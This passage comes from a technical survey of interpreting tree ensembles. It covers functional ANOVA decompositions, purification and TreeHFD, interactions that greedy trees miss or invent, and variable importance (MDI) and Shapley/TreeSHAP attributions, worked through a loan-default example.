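| Low | Low | −0.08 | −0.16 |
| Low | High | +0.12 | +0.04 |

The total variance of the scores is 0.0569. Income accounts for 0.0225 of that, debt for 0.0100 and the interaction for 0.0064. The remaining 0.0180 comes from the correlation between the income and debt effects, so it can't be attributed to either variable alone. The interaction's share has dropped from 27% to 11%, although the tree is the same. Any statement about how much of a tree is interaction therefore needs to specify the population and whether the scores are probabilities or log-odds.

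Purification can handle correlated inputs if the analyst knows how common each combination of values is. With such inputs, removing the averages over one variable may bring back non-zero averages over the other, so the algorithm repeats until nothing is left to move. Lengerich and colleagues prove that the number of repetitions grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy, and in their simulations almost everything moved in the first round.

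Knowing the distribution is harder. Lengerich and colleagues tried uniform weights, the observed frequencies and a mixture of the two on models trained to imitate COMPAS, a system that predicts reoffending and informs US bail decisions. The choice considerably changed the size of the main effects. Purification itself also mattered. In an ensemble trained on California house prices, the raw interaction between latitude and longitude implied that the most expensive property was in the Pacific Ocean. This disappeared once purification separated out the average effects of latitude and longitude.

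### From one tree to an ensemble

An ensemble may contain thousands of leaves, but many involve the same variables. Yang and colleagues first group the leaves of all trees by the set of variables on their paths, then add up each group and purify the result. In the loan tree, leaf A would go into the income group, and leaves B and C into the income-and-debt group. The method is exact because the regrouped terms still add up to the original model. The basic version treats the inputs as independent and uniformly distributed, while a weighted version uses the observed frequencies.

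Treating variables that share a path as interacting can greatly overstate the number of interactions. Yang and colleagues simulated an outcome that depends on five of ten variables, with a single interaction, between the first two. Among the boosted ensembles they tried, trees with two levels predicted best, with a typical error of 0.51 on new data, compared with 1.42 for one level and 0.69 for five. The two-level ensemble contained all 45 possible pairs of variables. When the researchers kept only the terms that helped prediction, the five relevant variables and the one real interaction remained, and the error fell to about 0.43.

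Two levels were also enough for simulated credit-card decisions, where deeper trees brought no improvement. For hourly bike rentals, the error fell from 0.66 with one level to 0.41 with two, and only to 0.40 with five. Most of the useful interactions thus seem to involve pairs. This is convenient because the tables used in purification become too large for interactions of four or more variables, and Yang and colleagues interpret nothing deeper than three levels.

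Park, Kong and Kim (2025), in *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model*, avoid purification by building trees whose terms average to zero from the start. For each variable, a tree multiplies its output by 1 on one side of the split and by a negative number on the other, chosen so that the multipliers average to zero over the data. In the loan data, 60% of applicants have low debt and 40% have high debt, so the multipliers for debt are 1 and −1.5. For income they are 1 and −1. Multiplying 0.08, the value for high income and low debt, by these numbers reproduces the whole interaction column for the original applicants. The ensembles predict about as well as ordinary Bayesian tree ensembles, but their zero-average condition applies to one variable at a time and does not account for correlations.

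### TreeHFD

*Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) addresses the case where inputs are correlated and the analyst has only a sample of data. TreeHFD works on one tree at a time and extends each split across the whole input space, which turns the leaves into a grid. For the loan tree, the debt split must also cut through leaf A, giving four cells, because the interaction takes different values in its two halves.

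Each term of the decomposition is constant within the cells of its grid, so it is a sum of cell indicators with unknown coefficients. TreeHFD finds the coefficients by least squares. The sum of squares includes the difference between the tree's output and the sum of the terms, as well as each term's deviations from the zero-average conditions. Decomposing a tree is thus another linear regression on 0/1 variables. Adding the results for all trees gives the decomposition of the ensemble.

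The theory assumes that the inputs have nonzero density throughout their range, although Bénard argues that the method still works without this assumption because every leaf contains data. When a grid cell is empty, the algorithm uses the value of the largest non-empty neighbouring cell. By default, it includes interactions between at most two variables.

Bénard tested TreeHFD on simulated data for which the correct decomposition is known. Each pair of the six inputs had a correlation of 0.5, and the outcome included two interactions, each the product of two inputs. TreeHFD's mean squared error was 0.04 for each interaction. The errors were 0.35 and 0.27 for TreeSHAP, a popular method that uses Shapley values to divide each prediction among the variables. The test favours TreeHFD because TreeSHAP is not designed to estimate this decomposition.

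On nine real data sets, main effects and pairwise interactions explained all but 0.1% to 3% of the variance in the outputs of boosted ensembles. With TreeHFD, interactions had correlations of at most 0.07 with their own main effects, whereas with TreeSHAP the highest correlation in each data set ranged from 0.13 to 0.90. For California house prices, the interaction between latitude and longitude accounted for 16% of the output variance according to TreeSHAP but 4% according to TreeHFD. Most of the difference comes from average effects that TreeSHAP left in the interaction, such as lower prices in the north and east of the state.

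TreeHFD's computing time grows exponentially with tree depth, so it suits boosted ensembles of shallow trees better than random forests, which need pruning first. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) later applied TreeHFD to models that use named concepts to interpret images taken from above. *Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2026) applied it to forests that estimate how a treatment's effect differs between people.

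### An exact decomposition for categories

When all inputs are categorical, as in the loan data, *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit formula that holds for any correlation between the inputs. The formula requires only the model's outputs, so it also works for models other than trees. For two yes/no variables, the interaction in each group is a constant divided by the group's share of the population, with a plus sign for two groups and a minus sign for the other two. For the original loan applicants, the constant is 0.024 and leaf C holds 20% of them, so its interaction is 0.024/0.20 = 0.12. For the new applicants, the constant is 0.016 and leaf C holds 40%, so its interaction is 0.016/0.40 = 0.04.

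Finding the constants means solving a linear system with one equation per combination of categories, which is practical up to about 10,000 combinations. On simulated data with up to ten variables, TreeHFD gave very similar results but satisfied the zero-correlation conditions only approximately, with errors of up to 0.009.

When some combinations of features never occur, more than one equation can match the tree. Suppose the bank had no applicants with high income and high debt. The equation 0.10 + 0.10L + 0.40H, which has no interaction term, would then match the tree for every remaining applicant, and so would the original equation with LH. No amount of data from this population could distinguish the two, because they differ only for the missing combination. Ferrere and colleagues resolve such ties by adding terms in order from simple to complex, which here means choosing the additive equation.

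Real data sets often have this problem. One describes 8,124 mushrooms using 22 variables, which have about 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so the data can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Ferrere and colleagues trained an ensemble on it with trees up to five levels deep, and main effects alone reproduced its outputs almost perfectly. For the observed mushrooms, an additive function could therefore replace trees whose paths used as many as five variables, although the two might disagree about other combinations.

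Main effects explained only 45% of the variance in the outputs of a random forest trained on Connect Four positions. They explained 0.3% for a neural network that classifies poker hands, which is expected because a card's value depends on the rest of the hand.

The same team extended the theory to numerical inputs in *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026), again assuming that no region within the inputs' range is empty. On six data sets, main effects and pairs explained at least 85% of the variance in the outputs of boosted tree ensembles. Main effects alone explained 91% when predicting income from census records and 86% when predicting the critical temperature of superconductors. The variance left unexplained by main effects and pairs is probably not all due to higher-order interactions, because the method approximates the steps of a tree with smooth polynomials.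 Bénard's grids, which follow the steps exactly, left only 1% of the variance unexplained for an ensemble trained on the same superconductor data.

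## Interactions that trees miss and interactions they invent

The decompositions in the previous section measure the interactions in a finished tree, which may differ from the interactions in the data. Greedy growing can miss a strong interaction completely, and a tree fitted to purely additive data will usually appear to contain interactions.

### When no single split helps

Suppose that income and debt no longer had any average effect on default, and that only the interaction from the loan data remained. Adding the interaction column from the previous section to the overall rate of 0.23 gives these rates:

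| Income | Debt | Share of applicants | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 30% | 0.31 |
| High | High | 20% | 0.11 |
| Low | Low | 30% | 0.15 |
| Low | High | 20% | 0.35 |

Applicants with high incomes now default at an average rate of 0.6 × 0.31 + 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.23, and so do applicants with low incomes. The averages for low and high debt are also 0.23. A split on either variable alone does not reduce the variance, although splitting on both would reduce it by 0.0096. If the algorithm requires every split to reduce the variance, it stops immediately and gives everyone a score of 0.23.

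This is a pure interaction. The standard example is an exclusive-or between two equally common conditions. If there were no other variables, an algorithm without a stopping rule would have to split on income or debt, and the next split would then find the pattern. With more variables to choose from, nothing leads it to pick these two. *Hidden Variables unseen by Random Forests* (Blum, Hiabu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a pair of variables that are independent of all the others. A split on one of the pair leaves the same average outcome on both sides, no matter how the tree has already split on the other variables, so any variable that seems to have an effect, even by chance, looks like a better choice.

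They tested how much this matters by simulating 500 cases at a time from

Y = 10(X₁ − 0.5)(X₂ − 0.5) + X₃ + X₄ + X₅ + X₆ + noise

where each input is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For any value of X₁, the first term averages zero over X₂, so X₁ has no effect by itself. Once a tree has split X₁ at 0.5, however, X₂ becomes the most useful variable. In the upper half, X₁ − 0.5 averages 0.25, so the expected outcome rises by 2.5 as X₂ goes from 0 to 1. In the lower half it falls by 2.5. Each of the other four variables changes the outcome by only 1.

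| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Predicting the overall mean | 1.027 |
| Random forest | 0.518 |
| Extremely randomized trees | 0.429 |
| Random Split Random Forests | 0.195 |
| Interaction Forests | 0.151 |

These errors measure the distance from the true function, so they exclude the noise. The interaction accounts for about 0.69 of the true function's variance, so a method that learned the other four effects perfectly but missed the interaction would have an error of 0.69. The random forest does somewhat better, presumably because its deep trees sometimes split on X₁ or X₂ by chance.

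More data helped surprisingly little, and a random forest trained on a million cases still had a larger error than the two best methods trained on 5,000. Random forests can limit each split to a random subset of the variables, which forces some splits on X₁ and X₂, but in this simulation the forests that considered all six variables at every split did best. Irrelevant variables make the problem worse. In another simulation, with almost pure interactions, going from 4 to 30 variables raised the random forest's error from 0.31 to 1.34 and that of Interaction Forests from 0.17 to 0.33.

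*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* explains why more data is such a weak remedy. For an exclusive-or hidden among d yes/no variables, each as likely to be yes as no, the chance that the path to a given input ever tests either relevant variable is at most

2(log₂ n + 2) / (d − 1)

where n is the number of training cases. With 1,001 variables and 1,024 cases, this is 2.4%. With about a million cases it is still only 4.4%. The proof starts by deleting one of the two relevant variables. The outcome is then unrelated to everything that remains, so the algorithm splits at random. Each split roughly halves the number of cases, so a path has only about log₂ n splits before it runs out of data, and the other relevant variable is unlikely to come up. A greedy tree therefore needs a number of cases that grows exponentially with d. For the best possible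 tree, the number grows only with log d.

Adding even a tiny main effect to a pure interaction can give the algorithm a place to start. A simulation in the same paper used the outcome x₁x₂ + 0.02x₁ without noise, where each x is either 1 or −1. The extra term has only 1/2,500 of the variance of the interaction, but the exponential growth disappeared. A greedy tree can generally find an interaction if it can add the variables one at a time, each with a visible effect after the earlier splits. The loan tree works this way, since income has an effect of its own and debt has a larger one after the split on income. With noisy data, though, halving the main effect roughly quadruples the minimum number of cases that the theory requires, until that number reaches the exponential limit.

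Weak main effects are a practical concern in genetics, where researchers have often used random forests to look for interactions between genes. In *Do little interactions get lost in dark random forests?*, Wright, Ziegler and König (2016) distinguish between capturing an interaction (identifying the variables involved) and detecting it (recognizing that their effect is an interaction). They simulated 1,000 people with 100 genetic variants, two of which interacted in most scenarios. Random forests often captured the interacting variants but tended to rank them below variants with separate effects. Methods for ranking pairs of variants rarely detected the interaction. In almost all scenarios, these methods picked out the pair more often when the two variants had only separate effects than when they had only an interaction. *SNP interaction detection with Random Forests in high-dimensional genetic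 data* adds that as the number of variants grows, forests' ability to find the interacting ones declines faster than their ability to find the others.

### What the remedies cost

Interaction Forests can split on two variables at once. At each step, the algorithm draws random pairs of variables with random cut-offs and considers seven ways to divide the group in two for each pair. Two are ordinary splits, and four separate one corner, such as low income and high debt, from everyone else. The last puts opposite corners together, which in the table of pure-interaction loans would group applicants with high income and low debt with those with low income and high debt. The two resulting groups have default rates of 0.326 and 0.134, so one step captures 96% of the variance that ordinary splits missed.

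Random Split Random Forests use ordinary splits but choose them in sets. The algorithm splits a group at random, finds the best ordinary split in each half, and repeats this with other random first splits. It then keeps the set of four groups that reduces the variance most. The algorithm can choose a first split that looks useless on its own, because it evaluates that split only after making the next ones.

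Both methods need to evaluate many more candidates. With 30 variables, Blum and colleagues allowed Interaction Forests up to 750 pairs per step, or 5,250 possible divisions. The extra work helps little if there is no pure interaction to find. On additive data with 30 variables, the error was 0.55 for an ordinary random forest, 0.51 for Interaction Forests and 0.57 for Random Split Random Forests. Interaction Forests also produce groups that are harder to describe, such as "high income and low debt, or low income and high debt". This is not a conjunction, so its indicator is not a simple product of conditions.

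The paper on statistical-computational trade-offs reviews several other options. The GUIDE algorithm tests pairs of variables before each split, which solves the exclusive-or but not a pure interaction among three variables. Allowing splits on products of up to k variables solves the problem up to that order, but the work per split grows as dᵏ for d variables. With 1,000 variables, searching pairs takes about a thousand times as long as searching single variables, and searching triples takes about a million times as long. Bayesian methods revise the tree at random and could in principle escape a bad first split, but they become greedier as the data set grows.

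Another approach is to consider more than one level of splits at a time. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) shows that searching two levels at a time is enough to recover an exclusive-or. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) reduces the computation by searching all combinations of splits near the top of the tree and growing the rest greedily. This works because greedy choices do less damage near the leaves than at the top.

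### Additive functions need too many leaves

Trees represent additive functions very inefficiently, and better searching does not help. Suppose the outcome is the number of "yes" answers to ten yes/no questions. A linear regression needs ten slopes, all equal to 1. A tree has to test all ten answers on every path, because any leaf that left one out would contain cases with different totals. So it needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves. These leaves have only 11 different outputs, but a tree cannot merge leaves from different branches.

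Each leaf adds error to the model because its output is estimated from limited data. If the noise has variance σ², the average of m cases has an expected squared error of σ²/m. A leaf with m of the n training cases receives about m/n of the new cases, so it adds about σ²/n to the overall error, regardless of its size. A tree with k leaves therefore has an error of about kσ²/n from noise alone. For the ten questions, a tree with 1,024 leaves has an error of about 1,024σ²/n, while a regression with ten slopes and an intercept has an error of about 11σ²/n.

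Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, extend this argument to numerical variables, for which no finite number of leaves is enough. Suppose s variables each have a smooth effect, and the tree cuts each of them into m intervals. Three quantities determine the error:

1. The number of leaves is mˢ, so noise contributes an error proportional to mˢ/n.
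2. The true function still varies within each leaf. This contributes an error proportional to 1/m², because narrower intervals leave less variation.
3. The total is smallest when the two errors are of similar size, which happens when m is proportional to n^(1/(s+2)).

The total error then shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(s+2)). Tan and colleagues prove that no way of choosing the leaves can improve on this rate. Methods designed for additive functions can reach an error of the order of

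max{ s log(d/s)/n, s/n^(2/3) }

where d is the total number of variables and s is the number that matter. The term with log(d/s) is the cost of finding the relevant variables, and the other is the cost of estimating s separate curves. In large samples the second term dominates, so the number of relevant variables no longer affects how fast the error falls.

| Relevant variables | Rate for a tree | Data needed to halve a tree's error | Data needed with an additive method |
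|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much | 2.8 times as much |
| 10 | n^(−1/6) | 64 times as much | 2.8 times as much |
| 20 | n^(−1/11) | 2,048 times as much | 2.8 times as much |

The tree's rate is the best that any method can achieve for smooth functions of s variables that may contain any interactions. A tree therefore converges no faster when the true function is additive, and it needs as much data as if the variables could interact in any way.

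The problem arises because the leaf indicators are orthogonal, so the tree estimates each leaf's coefficient from that leaf's data alone. In the example of the ten questions, the tree estimates the effect of the first answer separately in 512 pairs of leaves, while a linear regression estimates it once from all the data. Greedy growing is not the cause, because the bound holds even if someone who knows the true function chooses the leaves.

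The proof covers "honest" trees, which use one sample to choose the leaves and another to compute the averages. In simulations with 50 variables, 10 or 20 of them relevant, ordinary CART had larger errors than honest trees and improved at a similar rate. Random forests improved much faster because they average over many different sets of leaves, but still far more slowly than the best additive methods.

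Tan and colleagues suggest pooling information across leaves, for example by pulling each leaf's average towards the averages of the groups above it. Another remedy, discussed in the next section, is to add the original variables to the regression. An ensemble of trees with one split each also avoids the problem, because it is additive by construction.

### Effects that add and effects that multiply

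A tree can also contain an interaction only because of the scale on which the analyst measures the outcome. *Decision trees compensate for model misspecification* (Panton, Leech and Aitchison, 2023) illustrates this with made-up gemstone prices.

| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $300 |
| Blue | $200 | $600 |

If effects add, the table contains an interaction:

price = 100 + 100 × Blue + 200 × Large + 200 × (Blue × Large)

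Being blue adds $100 to the price of a small stone but $300 to the price of a large one. If effects multiply, there is no interaction, because blue always doubles the price and large always triples it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

ln(price) = 4.61 + 0.69 × Blue + 1.10 × Large

A tree needs the same four leaves on both scales, so you can't tell from its structure that the interaction is present in dollars and absent in logarithms. An ensemble of one-split trees can reproduce the table exactly in logarithms but not in dollars. If the four kinds of stone are equally common, the interaction accounts for 7% of the variance in dollar prices and none in their logarithms.

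This problem is hard to avoid. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that if two variables both affect an outcome, the effect of one must depend on the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both. Let r be the average outcome when neither condition holds, and let a and b be the averages when only one of them does. When both hold, effects that add give a + b − r, while effects that multiply give ab/r. These differ by (a − r)(b − r)/r, which is zero only if one of the conditions has no effect.

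The same issue arises with classifiers because analysts can express their scores as probabilities or log-odds. Suppose the odds of default are 1 to 9 at baseline and each of two risk factors triples them. The probability of default is then 0.10 with no risk factor, 0.25 with either one and 0.50 with both. The effects add up on the log-odds scale, but on the probability scale the combination is 0.10 higher than the separate effects would suggest. By contrast, no change of scale can remove the interaction in the loan tree.

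### Interactions from chance and missing information

If two variables have purely additive effects, an ideal tree would split on one of them first and then on the other in both branches, with the same effect in each. Boulesteix, Janitza and colleagues (2014) point out in *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature* that real trees almost never look like this. Random variation leads the algorithm to choose different variables in the two branches, stop earlier in one, or estimate different effects, all of which look like interactions. In groups as small as those in the loan data, the estimated effects of debt in the two branches would typically differ by about 0.1 by chance. The actual difference of 0.40 is much larger, but a tree diagram would look the same if the difference were small enough to be due to chance.

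Ensembles average out only some of this variation. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, compares a variable's effect in one case with its effect in others. In tree ensembles, individual comparisons can differ even for variables that act additively, so Oh averages many comparisons before deciding whether variables interact.

Panton and colleagues asked why ensembles of trees ten levels deep are common and often win prediction contests. Such depth seems to imply interactions among as many as ten variables, which should take enormous amounts of data to estimate. Even for two variables, an interaction half as large as a main effect takes 16 times as many cases to estimate equally well. They therefore looked for other reasons why depth might help, using simulations in which the given variables do not interact in the underlying process. Trees with three levels beat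 trees with one in each of the following cases.

| Simulation | Mean absolute error, one level | Mean absolute error, three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Too little training | 1.97 | 1.89 |
| Mixed populations | 1.166 | 1.143 |
| Missing variables | 7.41 | 7.04 |

Too little training can favor deeper trees. In one example, the outcome is the number of heads in ten coin flips, plus noise. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it, and a learning rate sets how much of each correction to apply. If the rate is too low, training stops before the ensemble has learned everything, and deeper trees help because each can correct more at once. When Panton and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each depth, the ranking reversed, with an error of 0.788 for one-level trees and 0.816 for three-level trees.

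**Mixed populations.** Suppose a quarter of the cases belong to group A and the rest to group B, but the data do not record which. Two coins are tossed for each case, and each head doubles the expected outcome in group A and halves it in group B. With two tails, the expected outcome is 1 in both groups. One head gives an average of 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.875, and two heads give 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 1.19. The first head lowers the average and the second raises it, although the coins do not interact within either group.

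**Missing variables.** Leaving variables out of the data can create an apparent interaction between those that remain. Suppose six people record the same coin toss, and each gets it wrong one time in ten. Each record of heads doubles the expected value of the quantity being predicted, but the model is given only three of the records. These also carry information about the missing ones, because all six depend on the same toss. The first record of heads among the three therefore multiplies the expected value by 2.8, the second by 6.7 and the third by 2.2. If the data included all six records, each record of heads would multiply it by 2.

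In the last two cases, unlike the first, the interactions are real features of the averages, given the variables the model has. A tree that includes them predicts better, and one-level trees could not match it however long they were trained. Doubling the number of trees made almost no difference in either simulation. The pattern comes from a group or a variable that nobody recorded, so it would be wrong to conclude that the coins influence each other's effects.

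An analyst who suspects a hidden structure of this kind can try to model it directly. In another simulation, the outcome was the sum of three counts, each with its own multiplicative effects. A zoo's data would have this form if it recorded only the total number of injuries its lions caused, without separating bites, scratches and headbutts. One-level trees had an error of 2.94. A sum of three multiplicative models, with 15 coefficients in total, had an error of 2.02, the same as an ensemble of 100 three-level trees. But replacing tree ensembles with such models was less successful on randomly selected real data.

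## One feature per split, and what it says about variable importance

Leaf indicators reproduce a tree's scores, but their coefficients do not show how much each input variable contributed. For example, leaf C's coefficient of 0.60 reflects income and debt jointly. The earlier regression with one variable per split avoids this problem. It also shows that the usual measure of variable importance in trees is an R², which explains several of that measure's faults.

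### From leaves to splits

A split feature has one value for inputs that go left at a split, another for inputs that go right, and zero for inputs that never reach the split. If N_L training cases go left and N_R go right, the values are

- N_R / √(N_L × N_R) for inputs that go left
- −N_L / √(N_L × N_R) for inputs that go right
- 0 for all other inputs

In the loan tree, let "left" mean low income at the first split and high debt at the second. The income split sends 100 applicants each way, so its feature is 1 or −1. The debt split sends 40 applicants left and 60 right. Since √(40 × 60) is about 49, its feature is 60/49 = 1.22 for high debt and −40/49 = −0.82 for low debt. Least squares then gives

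score = 0.23 + 0.13 × IncomeSplit + 0.196 × DebtSplit

| Leaf | IncomeSplit | DebtSplit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 | 0.23 − 0.13 = 0.10 |
| B | 1 | −0.82 | 0.23 + 0.13 − 0.16 = 0.20 |
| C | 1 | 1.22 | 0.23 + 0.13 + 0.24 = 0.60 |

Each term is the change in the average outcome as an applicant moves one step down the tree. For leaf C, the average rises from 0.23 to 0.36 at the income split and from 0.36 to 0.60 at the debt split. When the terms are added to the starting average, the intermediate averages cancel, so the result is always the leaf's own average. Agarwal and colleagues use this cancellation to prove that the regression reproduces any tree whose leaves predict averages.

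A tree starts as one group and each split adds one more, so a tree with K leaves has K − 1 splits. A regression with one feature per split and an intercept therefore has K coefficients, the same as the number of leaf indicators. The split features with the intercept and the leaf indicators are different codings of the same groups, like the different baselines in the loan tree's table of codings.

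Split features are orthogonal on the training data. Each feature has a value proportional to N_R for the N_L cases that go left and to −N_L for the N_R cases that go right, so it sums to zero and is orthogonal to the intercept. If one split lies below another, all the cases that reach the lower split went the same way at the upper one. The upper feature is therefore constant for those cases, and the products of the two features sum to that constant times the lower feature's sum, which is zero. Splits in separate branches have no cases in common, so their products are all zero.

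Klusowski (2021) proved the result for CART in *Universal Consistency of Decision Trees in High Dimensions*, an earlier version of *Large Scale Prediction with Decision Trees*. The proof also shows that the best split within a group is the one whose feature correlates most strongly with the residuals. *Convergence Rates of Oblique Regression Trees for Flexible Function Libraries* (2022) derives the features with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, a standard way of making variables orthogonal, and extends them to trees that split on weighted sums of inputs.

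The features are generally not orthogonal on other data. Among the 200 new applicants from the discussion of correlated inputs, 80 of the 100 people with low incomes have high debt. DebtSplit no longer averages zero in the low-income group, so it is correlated with IncomeSplit.

### Variable importance is an R²

The standard importance score for a variable in a tree is its mean decrease in impurity, or MDI. It adds up the variance reductions from all splits on that variable, weighting each by the share of training cases that reach the split. For a random forest, software averages the score over the trees. In the loan tree, each variable has only one split, so its MDI is that split's weighted variance reduction, which is 0.0169 for income and 0.0192 for debt.

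Agarwal and colleagues prove that a variable's MDI, divided by the variance of the outcome, is the R² of a regression on that variable's split features alone. The derivation is short:

1. The squares of a split feature add up to N, the number of cases that reach the split. For debt, they add up to 40 × 1.5 + 60 × 0.667 = 100.
2. Because the features are orthogonal, each coefficient stays the same when the others are left out, and the explained variances add up. A split with coefficient b explains b² × N/n of the variance, where n is the total number of cases.
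3. The coefficient is √(N_L × N_R)/N times the difference between the average outcomes on the two sides. The explained variance is therefore N_L × N_R × (difference)² / (N × n), which is also the split's weighted variance reduction.
4. Adding this up over all splits on a variable gives its MDI, and dividing by the variance of the outcome gives R².

For the loan tree, R² is 0.0169/0.1771 = 0.095 for income and 0.0192/0.1771 = 0.108 for debt. Together they make up the tree's R² of 0.204.

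A regression on high debt alone explains only 5.4% of the variance, half of the 10.8% that DebtSplit explains. DebtSplit explains more because it is zero for everyone with a high income, so it also contains information about income. Half of debt's MDI is the interaction found earlier by purification, and MDI assigns all of that interaction to debt only because the tree splits on debt second.

### Why irrelevant variables can look important

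The R² in the theorem comes from the same data that the regression was fitted to, and such an R² tends to rise with every added variable, even a column of random numbers. Agarwal and colleagues work out the size of this effect for a fixed tree and outcomes with a noise variance of σ²:

expected MDI = MDI without noise + σ² × (number of splits on the variable) / n

In the loan data, the variance left within the leaves averages about 0.14, so one split adds only 0.0007 to a variable's MDI. But a variable with 50 splits would get an MDI of about 0.035 even if it had nothing to do with default, which is almost as much variance as the entire loan tree explains. The bias should be worse if the algorithm used the same outcomes to choose the splits.

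Some variables get more splits than others. A numerical variable has many possible cut-offs, while a yes/no variable has one. Correlated variables compete for the same splits, so each gets fewer. Agarwal and colleagues tested both problems in simulations.

In the first simulation, the outcome depended on a coin flip, and the data also contained four irrelevant variables with more possible values. MDI was the only importance measure compared that failed to identify the coin flip as the relevant variable. The other simulation had 250 cases and 100 variables, 50 of them correlated with one another. Six of those 50 affected the outcome. When these six explained only 10% of the variance and the correlations were strong, MDI ranked the uncorrelated, irrelevant variables above them on average.

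Some software computes MDI on cases it did not use to grow the tree. The choice of splits is then independent of the noise in those cases, but the formula already assumes this independence, so variables with more splits still have an advantage.

### The order of the splits

Adding up each variable's terms gives its attribution for a single prediction. For applicants in leaf C, income gets +0.13 and debt gets +0.24. The Saabas method, an unpublished heuristic, gives the same numbers by following an input down the tree and crediting each change in the average to the variable at that split. *Individualized and Global Feature Attributions for Gradient Boosted Trees* (2022) extends the method to boosted trees with penalized leaf values.

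The attribution depends on the order of the splits. Suppose the bank forces the tree to split on debt first and then on income in both branches. The new tree has four leaves, two of them with a score of 0.10, and gives every applicant the same score as before. But an applicant with low income and high debt now moves from 0.23 to 0.35 at the debt split (+0.12) and from 0.35 to 0.60 at the income split (+0.25), so income now contributes more than debt.

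Variable importance changes as well. In the original tree, debt has a higher R² (0.108) than income (0.095). In the debt-first tree, income has a higher R² (0.150) than debt (0.054). A bank that ranked variables by MDI would put income and debt in opposite orders depending on which tree it used, even though both trees give every applicant the same prediction.

A variable can even lose credit when a model starts to rely on it more. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) show this in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* with two small trees for disease risk. In the first, risk is 80 for people with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. The tree splits on fever first. If all four combinations of symptoms are equally common, someone with both gets +20 for fever and +40 for cough. The second tree relies more on cough, adding 10 to the risk of anyone who has one, so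 it splits on cough first. The same person's credit for cough then drops from 40 to 25.

The imbalance grows with the number of conditions. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) points out that when a high score requires several conditions at once, the Saabas method gives splits near the root much less credit than splits near the leaves. If a score is 1 when ten independent conditions all hold and 0 otherwise, and each condition holds with probability 1/2, then for an input that meets all ten, the first split gets 1/1,024 and the last gets 1/2, even though all ten conditions are equally necessary.

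### Averaging over the orders

Shapley values remove this dependence by averaging over all possible orders. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a gain among the players who produced it. Here the players are the input variables. Let v(S) be the average score when only the variables in the set S are known. With two variables, income gets

½ × [v(income) − v(nothing)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(debt)]

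For applicants with low income and high debt, income's attribution is ½ × (0.36 − 0.23) + ½ × (0.60 − 0.35) = 0.19, and debt's is ½ × (0.12 + 0.24) = 0.18. The table gives the attributions for all four groups of applicants, with income before debt in each cell.

| Income | Debt | Income-first tree | Debt-first tree | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | −0.13, 0 | −0.05, −0.08 | −0.09, −0.04 |
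| High | High | −0.13, 0 | −0.25, +0.12 | −0.19, +0.06 |
| Low | Low | +0.13, −0.16 | +0.05, −0.08 | +0.09, −0.12 |
| Low | High | +0.13, +0.24 | +0.25, +0.12 | +0.19, +0.18 |

For a given definition of v, Shapley values are the only attributions that add up to the prediction, give nothing to missing variables and never reduce a variable's credit when its effect grows. In the disease example, cough's Shapley value rises from 30 to 35. Lundberg and colleagues showed the first disease tree to 34 online workers and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between the two symptoms. The most common answer was equal shares, which matches the Shapley values. Fewer workers chose the Saabas division than gave more credit to fever. This supports treating two symptoms equally when their roles are symmetrical, but the question did not cover less symmetrical cases.

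Averaging over orders can also fix MDI. In *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*, Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021) prove that MDI scores are Shapley values if all inputs are categorical, the trees choose their split variables completely at random, and both the data and the number of trees are unlimited. Their proof uses entropy to measure impurity, but for two yes/no variables the same averaging works with variance. Half of the random trees for the loan data would start with income and half with debt, so income would have an average R² of 0.123 and debt 0.081. The result no longer holds when each split uses the best of several candidate variables, as in ordinary random forests, because a strong variable can then keep a weaker one from appearing.

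Shapley values divide the credit between variables when the order of the splits is arbitrary, but they don't show how the variables work together. For applicants with high income and high debt, debt gets +0.06, although paying it off would not change their score. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, explain that a Shapley value combines a variable's main effect with a share of its interactions. The +0.06 is debt's main effect of +0.12 plus half of the −0.12 interaction between debt and income.

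### Correlated inputs and TreeSHAP

The work of computing Shapley values from the definition doubles with every additional variable. The TreeSHAP algorithm of Lundberg and colleagues avoids this by tracking what share of all sets of variables would lead to each leaf. They report that it explains a prediction from 1,000 trees, each ten levels deep, in 0.08 seconds.

When inputs are correlated, the Shapley values depend on how v handles unknown variables. The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP follows both branches at any split on an unknown variable and weights each branch by the number of training cases that reached it. The interventional version replaces unknown values with those of other people in a background data set.

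Suppose the default rates of the 200 new applicants match the tree's scores, so that the average is 0.31. The score for an applicant with low income and high debt is 0.29 above that average.

| Method | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, income-first tree | +0.23 | +0.06 |
| Path-dependent, debt-first tree | +0.095 | +0.195 |
| Interventional, either tree | +0.17 | +0.12 |

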